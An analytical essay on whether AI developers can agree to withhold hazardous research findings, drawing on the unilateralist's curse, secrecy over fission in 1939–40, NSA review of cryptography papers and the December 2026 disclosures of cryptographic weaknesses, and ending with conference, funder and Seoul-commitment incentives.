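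Others replied that a few compact ideas do most to open up a field, and gave Claude Shannon's information theory as an example. They contrasted it with the transistor, which several groups were close to inventing. A sceptic answered that Shannon was one of the first people to face the problem, and that somebody else would soon have solved it.

Other developers would probably soon find most ways to cut training costs, because many well-funded companies are looking for them. A fundamentally new way of building AI might take others much longer to find, but a laboratory that found one would struggle to know how close others were.

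Strict rules might also push risky research into what the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) called a "black market", where rejected work circulates without scrutiny. But the institute thought this was unlikely to outweigh the benefits of stricter norms. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need reputable publications to advance their careers, so they gain little by releasing a rejected paper elsewhere. The paper would also get less attention without a journal's approval.

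The career argument is weaker inside companies that publish little, where researchers build their reputations in other ways. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* said that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally". That may spare nearby laboratories some duplicated work, but it also means that secrets spread among competitors without anyone deciding to share them.

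The institute worried about suppression too, and proposed that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. Such a list would expose prejudice against particular groups. But if it included papers rejected as infohazards, it could show malicious readers where to look, as Navaie's public log could.

### Why separate decisions release too much

The best argument for a common rule applies even if every organisation is honest and cares only about the public good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one of several groups can act alone, harmful actions happen too often. For example, a secret known to several groups becomes public if just one of them publishes it.

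Suppose that *n* groups have all made the same harmful discovery, and that each independently has a probability *p* of misjudging it as safe and publishing it. One such misjudgement is enough to make the discovery public, however careful the other groups are. The chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If *p* is 0.1, this is 41% for five groups and 88% for twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues gave the hydrogen bomb as a possible example. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy. Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether the magazine's staff were wrong.

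Real alignment organisations read the same forums and consult the same experts, so they tend to be right or wrong together. In the table, "half shared" means that all the groups make one common judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time. Each group's error rate is always 10%.

| Groups that know the finding | Independent judgement | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
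| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Correlation between groups' judgements weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also limits what a common procedure can fix. If five groups with half-shared judgement decide by majority vote, the chance of releasing a harmful finding falls from 25% to about 5%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from cases where everyone makes the same mistake, and sharing criteria and reviewers would make such cases more common.

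A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical forum post, similarly argued that if 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, a vote counts that opinion as a majority even if the other 10% reached the opposite view by many separate routes. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning they should form independent opinions but act on the combined result.

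### Agreeing without sharing the secret

Groups could try to resolve their differences by discussing the evidence, but doing so spreads the hazardous information. They may not know who else has made the discovery. Bostrom and colleagues therefore considered rules that need no communication. One is to imagine how the other groups would vote and publish only if a majority would approve. Another is to require a wider margin of benefit before publishing.

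Suppose four groups each estimate a finding's value to the world, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1 and each group publishes whenever its own estimate is above zero, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculated that the best policy for four groups is to publish only when the estimate is above 1, which lowers that chance to about 9%. However, this policy also raises the chance that a good finding, with a true value of +1, stays unpublished, from less than 0.1% to about 6%.

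A laboratory could adopt such a margin on its own today. But it would have to guess how many other groups knew the finding, and its restraint would achieve little unless they did the same.

### What a common veto would suppress

Giving every group a veto prevents any one group from acting on its own mistake, but Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that it also reverses the bias, so that too little happens. The next table compares three rules for five groups that judge independently. Each group misjudges 10% of harmful findings as safe and 10% of useful findings as harmful. The last two columns assume 1,000 findings, 20 of them harmful.

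| Rule | Chance a harmful finding gets out | Chance a useful finding stays hidden | Harmful findings released | Useful findings suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 41% | 0.001% | 8 | 0 |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.2 | 8 |
| Any group may veto | 0.001% | 41% | 0 | 401 |

Moving from free publication to a majority vote prevents about eight harmful releases and suppresses about as many useful findings, which is worthwhile if a harmful release does even slightly more damage than suppressing a useful finding. Moving from a majority vote to a veto suppresses about 2,300 more useful findings for each extra harmful release it prevents, so a veto makes sense only for findings that could be catastrophic.

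The figures also assume equal error rates. Reviewers who know they will take the blame for publishing a dangerous paper, but not for withholding a useful one, will probably err towards secrecy. A veto would then block even more useful papers.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and rejects any general principle of conformity. Its author cites people who did good by defying those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. The author also argues that loyalty, lack of funding and fear of punishment already discourage independent action, and thinks that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the harms.

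Bostrom and colleagues had conceded much of this. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. But they suggested people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They also thought science now has less need for extra rebellion because it rewards originality with honours and prizes.

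The post's examples are also of limited use for judging infohazard policies. The author accepts that weapons technology needs particular caution, but doubts that altruists acting alone add much to the danger. Whether capability insights need the same caution depends largely on whether they are more like weapons technology or ordinary science, which Conjecture's supporters and critics already disagree about. The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, which fits small alignment non-profits better than companies with products to sell.

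Finally, a common rule restrains only the groups that join. If five of twenty groups with the same harmful finding agree to decide by majority vote and the other fifteen decide alone, the chance of release falls only from 88% to about 80%. If fifteen join, it is still 41%. It falls almost to zero only when all twenty join. The first organisations to join therefore give the public little extra protection until most of the others follow.

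## When have rivals agreed to withhold the same findings?

In 1939, some nuclear physicists asked others to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Most of the British and American physicists they approached agreed, but one laboratory in Paris refused and the plan collapsed. American physicists had more success a year later, when they sent papers that might be unsafe to publish to a committee before printing them. Cryptographers began a voluntary review of their papers in the early 1980s. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld weaknesses that each had found in the cryptography protecting the internet.

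### One refusal in 1939

The idea of a pact came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. Weart reconstructed the story in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) from the participants' papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They correctly thought the reaction he had in mind would not work, and they suspected he wanted to make money from the idea because he had patented it.

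In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, it would start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction because it was unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen.

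On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was about to publish on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative, and in it Szilard promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. No cable came for weeks. Fermi also wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did, but didn't mention secrecy. The French assumed that the idea had lapsed, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

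Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing by then. Fermi disliked withholding it but accepted his colleagues' majority view and asked *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

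Szilard's circle then telegraphed a much more careful proposal to Paris at the end of March. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on uranium promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but agreed to take part.

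About a week later Joliot replied that the French would publish. The team later recalled several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open exchange between scientists of all countries.
- If others published first, the team could lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power.
- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing.
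- Copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

A news report made matters worse by mistakenly crediting the Washington group with having already observed what the French had just published. The group had seen only delayed neutrons, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, Smyth attributed Joliot's refusal to a single letter in *Physical Review*. Weart's longer list of reasons is more convincing because it draws on the French team's recollections.

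The first team to withhold its findings may fear losing credit to rivals who publish, which is a first-mover disadvantage. A better-placed organiser might at least have made the French team less doubtful that others would comply. Weart thought the French would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which then began official research.

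### Review through the journals in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Their colleagues in the United States, which was still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard withheld a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. The US government offered no help. At a meeting in April 1940, Szilard got only an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

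The most valuable secret of that spring was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

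Secrecy also misled allies. The British continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice of moderator, when Fermi and Anderson's figure could have led them to reconsider.

In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step in making plutonium, weeks after Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the whole route from uranium to plutonium. The Berkeley physicists broke no promise, but they had not seen the connection with fission research and so did not recognise their result as hazardous. A pact that relies on authors to report their own dangerous findings will miss such cases.

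Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, when he proposed that it control publication through the journals. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June. According to Smyth, editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing, directly or through the chairman of the parent committee. Breit usually circulated them to a subcommittee of six, including himself, and told the editors its decision.

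The subcommittee cleared some papers as harmless and restricted others to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, although it had no legal power to do so.

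Smyth called the scheme "purely voluntary" and reported complete cooperation. It was still nominally in force in June 1945, but it was busy only briefly, because most physicists soon joined the war effort and editors then had hardly any papers to refer to the committee. The committee shows that scientists can organise secrecy for themselves in an emergency, but it is unknown how long they would have kept it up in peacetime.

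### The NSA reviews cryptography papers

In the 1970s university researchers began to design their own strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn about weaknesses in American codes. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the dispute that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned an engineering society that presenting certain papers might be illegal. The following year the government briefly used its legal powers to keep secret an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.

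The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought security clearance, so they accepted the need for restraint only as a working hypothesis.

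Under the group's proposal, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers did not have to take part or comply, but they had a reason to. Landau noted in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the NSA had made clear it was also considering asking for a law that would make review compulsory.

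Davida was the only member to dissent. Davida argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. Davida also feared that voluntary review would be a step towards compulsory review, and questioned whether the government could lawfully control such publications. Davida thought the public gained more from open research than the NSA lost, and that the agency should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

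Research that made the NSA's interceptions harder would also have benefited the public by making foreign eavesdropping harder. Landau gave the example of 1972 and 1973, when the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain with the help of information from unencrypted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture.

Other institutions gave lukewarm support. The main computer science society encouraged authors to send their papers to the NSA but did not check whether they had. The American Mathematical Society publicised the NSA's requests without endorsing them. Advisers to the National Science Foundation preferred that researchers only inform the NSA about their papers, and that the NSA go to court if it wanted to stop one. A 1981 Christian Science Monitor editorial, *A 'threat' to free research*, contrasted the proposal with the atomic scientists' silence and found no comparable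 urgency.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein, and thought two had implications for national security. The authors and the agency resolved both cases. Landau counted 35 reviewed papers, with minor changes to two. Wallerstein put the field's output at under 100 papers a year, so over two years the reviewed papers would make up at least 18–23% of the total. The true share could be much higher, because neither Wallerstein nor Landau says how many authors did not take part.

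The best-known breach came in 1989, when John Gilmore, a computer consultant, sent more than 8,000 sites a paper on fast, cheap encryption that Xerox had not published (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). Xerox executives said that the NSA had preferred that Xerox not publish it, but that the decision was commercial. The NSA had no record of reviewing it. Ralph Merkle, the Xerox researcher who wrote the paper, had given it to several colleagues for comment, and one of them passed it to Gilmore.

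The NSA had worried about something similar from the start, because authors were showing their papers to others while it was still reviewing them. It thought one "blockbuster" result might get out and do serious damage.

Even so, the review survived for many years. In 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that the procedure was still in effect, that the agency had requested few changes, and that academic research had apparently suffered no lasting harm. Davida, however, told Markoff that the NSA had "bullied the academic community". Neither side's evidence would include research that people decided not to begin. A scheme that requires so few changes from authors is easy to sustain, so its survival is little evidence of whether they would have withheld an important result.

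### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

VandeHei (2026) described the latest case in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. These conversations had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months.

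Rumours were spreading by 30 November, when Schneier (2026) noted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that experts had formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine any such results found by AI. Two days later the NSA urged faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to their discoveries. They had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and were tightening security around their most capable models.

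Both companies reported to the government, which could coordinate their disclosures without either showing its work to a rival. Their statement does not describe any agreement between them. This arrangement avoided a problem Szilard faced, because his pact required competing laboratories to exchange manuscripts. It also gave both companies public credit on the same day, so neither had to publish its methods to claim the discovery.

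Outsiders can check very little of this. The best independent confirmation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Whether the government also asked the companies to stop looking is disputed. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

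*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed such accounts. An agency could deny slowing AI in general and still have asked for a pause in one area. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause, and defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. A pause would also restrict researchers much more than an infohazard policy normally does, since it stops them from making a discovery as well as from sharing it.

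Partial disclosure also had drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two government notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", while in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. No algorithm had been named, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people filled the information vacuum with increasingly dire speculation. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by more than a quarter between Tuesday and Saturday of that week, though full disclosure might also have caused a fall.

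### Should the companies have published?

Three cryptographers took different positions that week, but they were partly answering different questions. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued in *Fortune* that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This was an argument against a pause, but she still favoured careful disclosure.

Bruce Schneier and Nick Sullivan disagreed about disclosure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported Schneier's view that openness improves security and vagueness does not. Schneier expected other researchers to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI tools, and thought some might already have. Sullivan, who has worked on cryptographic systems at Apple and Cloudflare, accepted that others might reproduce them but thought temporary secrecy could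 give defenders time.

Whether withholding the findings gives defenders enough time depends on how quickly others make the same discovery and how quickly defenders can act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, about seven months after their statement. If other groups would take a year on average to find the weaknesses, with the same chance of success each month, the chance that the secret lasts seven months is about 56%. If they would take three months on average, it is about 10%. For an organisation that needs three years to switch, the chance that the secret lasts long enough is about 5%, even if other groups would take a year on average.

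Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which supports Schneier's expectation of quick rediscovery. But both have unusually capable unreleased models, so other groups may be slower.

Sullivan's position is stronger because organisations can protect themselves without knowing the withheld methods. They can move to the new standards without knowing which older algorithm is weak or how an attack works. But withholding the methods makes it harder to decide how urgently to act, and independent experts cannot check whether the companies have fully understood the weaknesses.

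Anthropic had been far more open in July about its attack on HAWK, then a candidate for a US post-quantum standard. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Because nobody had deployed HAWK, publishing the attack gave defenders everything they needed at almost no risk.

Anthropic also published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms before the December statement. One of the algorithms, ML-KEM, is part of the NSA's migration plans, so Anthropic evidently does not withhold every result about an algorithm that people rely on. Johnson reported that the weaknesses were too slight to justify abandoning either algorithm. Schneier had likewise distinguished a publishable result, even a bombshell, from one that breaks real traffic. Anthropic's decisions are consistent with judging attacks by their practical danger, but the company has not said that it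 does this.

### Do few holders, a specific danger and a trusted coordinator explain success?

The table compares the cases, with fission divided into its two attempts.

| | Fission, 1939 | Fission in the US, 1940 | Cryptography papers, 1980s | Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the findings | Mainly groups at Columbia and in Paris | University physicists | A few dozen researchers | Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google |
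| Who coordinated | Szilard and friends | Breit, with journal editors | The NSA | The US government |
| What they withheld | Columbia's papers, for a few weeks | Results on carbon, plutonium and reactors | Very little | Methods, names of algorithms and discovery dates |
| Who broke ranks | Joliot's team published, but had never agreed | Nobody, by Smyth's account, once review began | Gilmore circulated Merkle's paper in 1989 | Nobody identified, though rumours spread |
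| What ended or sustained it | Joliot's refusal ended it | War sustained it | Light demands and the prospect of a law sustained it | Still in force in early December |

Weart found that only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the crucial experiment in 1939, yet they failed to agree to withhold their results. Having few groups makes an agreement easier to arrange, but it also makes each group's refusal decisive.

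The physicists of 1939 also disagreed about the danger. Fermi, Bohr and the French physicists thought a bomb was probably many years away. They were right about the kind then under discussion, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. By June 1940 German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such review, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

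Breit's proposal closely resembled the one Joliot had rejected. In both, authors would send papers to journals, trusted researchers would see them privately, and a dated record would protect credit for each discovery. The design therefore cannot explain why only Breit's succeeded. Breit had standing that Szilard lacked, but the war had also become much more threatening. Because both changed at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

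The NSA had the expertise to judge cryptography papers, but many researchers distrusted it because its interests conflicted with theirs. The same conflict could arise again in 2026, since an agency that intercepts communications could benefit from a weakness nobody else knows about. In this case, however, the agency urged everyone to abandon the affected cryptography, which makes the weakness less useful to the agency as well as to its rivals.

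Control over publication mattered too. One editor at *Physical Review* handled nearly every important American physics paper, so Breit could reach authors whom Szilard had never met. By 1989, Gilmore could bypass journals by using a computer network. Today's AI developers control what their own staff publish, but independent researchers can post their findings online without anyone's approval.

The three conditions therefore plausibly aid secrecy, but four attempts are too few to show whether they are sufficient or which matters most. Wallerstein had similar doubts about copying the cryptography review in other fields. The review depended on a small community of colleagues, a government agency that used the research itself, and a low rate of problem papers, and few other sciences had all of these.

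### Why one secret does not make a policy

Because the December statement sets no rules for later discoveries, OpenAI could find another weakness next year and publish it without waiting for Anthropic or explaining its decision. The companies also did not say when they would release the methods they are withholding now.

The two older reviews came closer to a shared policy because they applied to papers not yet written. Breit's parent committee even covered every field of possible military interest. But one review relied on a war and the other on an agency with a direct stake in the subject, circumstances that AI laboratories do not normally share.

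Rivals also find it harder to agree to withhold capability insights than weaknesses in cryptography. Companies that use the internet have good reason to want those weaknesses fixed, and the details are safe to publish once enough organisations have switched to a fix. A cheaper way to train AI models has no equivalent fix, and there is no obvious date when publishing it becomes safe.

The fission precedent is even less encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI development as a whole. American physicists hid their results from Germany to keep it behind, but used those results to pursue nuclear energy themselves. By November 1941, the US government had approved 16 uranium research projects worth about $300,000. AI companies could similarly agree to hide training methods from foreign rivals while using those methods themselves.

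## Can norms, conferences and voluntary commitments raise uptake?

American physicists accepted review of their papers in 1940 because of a war, and cryptographers accepted it in the 1980s partly because the NSA might otherwise have sought legislation. Most AI findings face neither pressure, but other people can still change an organisation's incentives to adopt an infohazard policy. Colleagues can make it respectable to withhold a result, conferences and funders can attach conditions to acceptance and funding, and rival organisations can agree to adopt a policy together.

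### OpenAI's example in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November.

An example like this mainly makes it easier for other organisations to do the same later. OpenAI had to defend an unfamiliar decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya reported that some researchers supported it, but many prominent researchers openly criticised it. One critic, Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. A laboratory that withheld a model a year later could cite OpenAI's precedent and would probably have met less suspicion.

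OpenAI withheld the GPT-2 model but published a paper describing how it worked. Its example therefore did little to encourage policies like Conjecture's, which would withhold the methods. Most researchers in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction as OpenAI, insisting that the methods be described but not that the trained model be released.

A laboratory that copied OpenAI's staged release would also have had to work out how to decide its own cases. Whittlestone and Ovadya listed five questions for the field to settle: what forms of release are possible, when to use each, how to reach a decision, who takes part, and who manages and pays for the process. Forms of release alone vary in content, timing and audience, and a staged release is one combination of these.

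It is hard to tell whether anyone followed OpenAI's example. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed the risk of abuse before sharing research, but GPT-2 may not have influenced that practice. Wasil and colleagues noted that DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis later suggested to TIME that the industry's culture of open publishing might need to end. DeepMind did tighten its publication rules, though apparently for commercial reasons. Informal norms are easy to evade because an organisation can cite safety when its real reason is commercial.

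### Recommendations, and why cheap ones spread

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, tried to develop more general advice. It hosted two workshops with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in May 2020. In 2021 it published recommendations on responsible publication for researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute drew on the workshops to propose that researchers publish the results they expect, including the social effects, before starting a project. This could reveal a hazard while the team can still choose another question. But it would often miss capability insights, which safety researchers tend to find by accident. The institute also wanted stricter publication requirements for riskier papers.

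Another suggestion, from a forum discussion, is to consult at least five peers from different organisations before publishing on a sensitive subject. Clear norms of this kind might lead to more publication, because people who don't know how to handle a possible hazard sometimes publish nothing. But five more people would then know the finding, and if each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 5%.

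Recommendations are not binding, and researchers seem readier to follow those that take little effort. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly, while none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, and with so small a sample the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if researchers adopt a practice more readily when it takes a paragraph than when it takes months of work. An infohazard policy takes up reviewers' time for as long as it is in force, so the effort it requires is closer to that of an independent check than to that of a discussion of limitations.

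### What a conference can demand

Conferences have more leverage, because researchers need accepted papers to advance their careers. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact. It has since replaced the separate statement with checklist questions for authors, and its reviewers can refer a paper for ethics review. ICLR, another leading conference, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

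Authors can satisfy such a rule with a few bland sentences. The Montreal institute warned that the statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research, written only to stop the conference from rejecting the paper unread. Authors also write the statements at the end of a project, often after posting the paper online, when withholding anything would achieve little.

The effect on publication is hard to measure. Counting statements shows only that authors complied. An effective infohazard policy would lead some authors to change or withhold a paper, but conference organisers never see the papers that authors decide not to submit. Organisers could ask authors whether they had removed anything because of possible harm, which would at least capture partial withholding.

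Navaie wants conferences to require much more from papers that make consequential safety claims, including replication materials, reports of adversarial testing and a register of uncertainties. The proposal follows the example of CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials that researchers follow because doing so helps them get published. A laboratory that refused to do the extra work would lose the publication, so refusing would no longer give it a competitive advantage.

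A conference could apply the same pressure for infohazards by requiring authors to link to their organisation's policy and name whoever reviewed the paper for possible harm. In the invented game between two laboratories, if B does nothing, A gets 0 by also doing nothing, −1 by adopting a policy publicly and 2 by withholding the same findings privately. If only public adopters could submit papers, A would prefer public adoption to doing nothing once access to the conference was worth more than 1, but would prefer it to private withholding only if access was worth more than 3.

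A university group might value a leading conference that highly. Many AI companies would not, given how little they publish.

A conference would also have to check what authors told it. Navaie proposes checking accepted papers at random, so that a group cannot predict which of its claims the conference will examine. If a conference checked 5% of accepted papers, a group with 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one check. An inspector could confirm that the named reviewer existed and had read the paper, but could not tell whether the organisation had leaked some other finding or withheld a harmless one.

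### Funders and buyers

Funders can reach the small alignment groups that praised Conjecture's policy without adopting it. If these groups held back mainly for practical reasons, money would help. A funder could pay for a lawyer to draft common terms, for reviewers' time, or for a coordinator shared by several groups. It could then require a published policy as a condition of later grants.

Navaie proposes that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims. This would spread the cost of checking across the field instead of leaving it to individual laboratories.

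A grantee could take the money, publish a standard policy and never apply it. The funder can best detect this at renewal, by asking how many projects went through review and speaking to the reviewers. It has no such leverage over OpenAI or Google, which don't depend on grants.

Navaie's third route is through regulators and buyers. Officials could write research standards into codes of practice under the EU's AI Act or into government purchasing rules, and a laboratory that complied would recover some of its costs through sales. Navaie expects change to begin with conferences and funders, because laboratories won't adopt the code on their own and regulation takes too long.

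Navaie accepts that none of these routes removes the first-mover disadvantage for a laboratory competing purely on capability. This is a serious limitation for a policy like Conjecture's, since such laboratories compete on capability insights. The routes are better suited to findings about safety and misuse, because researchers want outsiders to read and believe them.

Stricter rules could also favour large organisations, because a two-person research group cannot easily assemble a review committee with an independent member and an outside expert. Navaie suggests paying for shared tools and computing time to ease the burden of verification. A shared review committee would likewise ease the burden of reviewing infohazards.

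### Disclosing the policy without the findings

An organisation that won't publish its full rules might still agree to publish some facts about them. A useful disclosure commitment would cover:

- whether the organisation has an infohazard policy, and which kinds of findings it covers
- who decides, and who hears appeals
- how many projects it reviewed in the past year
- how many it withheld, and how many it later released
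- what it changed in the policy, and why

This is much easier for an organisation than public adoption, because it doesn't have to reveal its findings or its detailed criteria. Anthropic has already acknowledged having a formal review, so it would mainly be adding names and numbers.

Published counts of withheld work could mislead readers or reveal sensitive information. Conjecture classifies whole projects, so it could withhold a hundred ideas and truthfully report one secret project. A count of zero might mean that a laboratory found nothing dangerous or that its reviewers never looked. In a small organisation, a well-informed rival could infer from a rise from zero to one that a particular team had found something. Reporting ranges, or averages over several years, would reduce that risk.

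AI companies have already made several public promises to governments, which give some idea of what a disclosure commitment might achieve.

| Promise | Who signed | What they promised | Evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | Average score of 53%, on public evidence up to the end of 2024 |
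| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, then four more | A published framework for managing severe risks | 12 frameworks by December 2025 |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Six companies | Independent audits and internal controls | Too early to judge |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Ten principles for responsible development | Too early to judge |

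These are evidence of whether companies publish what they said they would, but none is a promise to withhold research.

### The Seoul frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would assess and respond to severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published one as of December 2025. Ten of the 12 were among the 16 original signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and the other two were among the four that joined later.

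The summit did not prompt all 12, because several companies had started publishing such documents earlier, including Anthropic in September 2023. But the promise probably led others to publish sooner. In Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a campaign group said that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. Meta and xAI had both published frameworks by the end of that year.

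*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a frontier safety policy. Two of the eight had published something similar. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung wrote a framework for on-device AI. A company that had promised to publish an infohazard policy could likewise offer its general publication guidelines instead.

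The contents of the 12 frameworks are less encouraging than their number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

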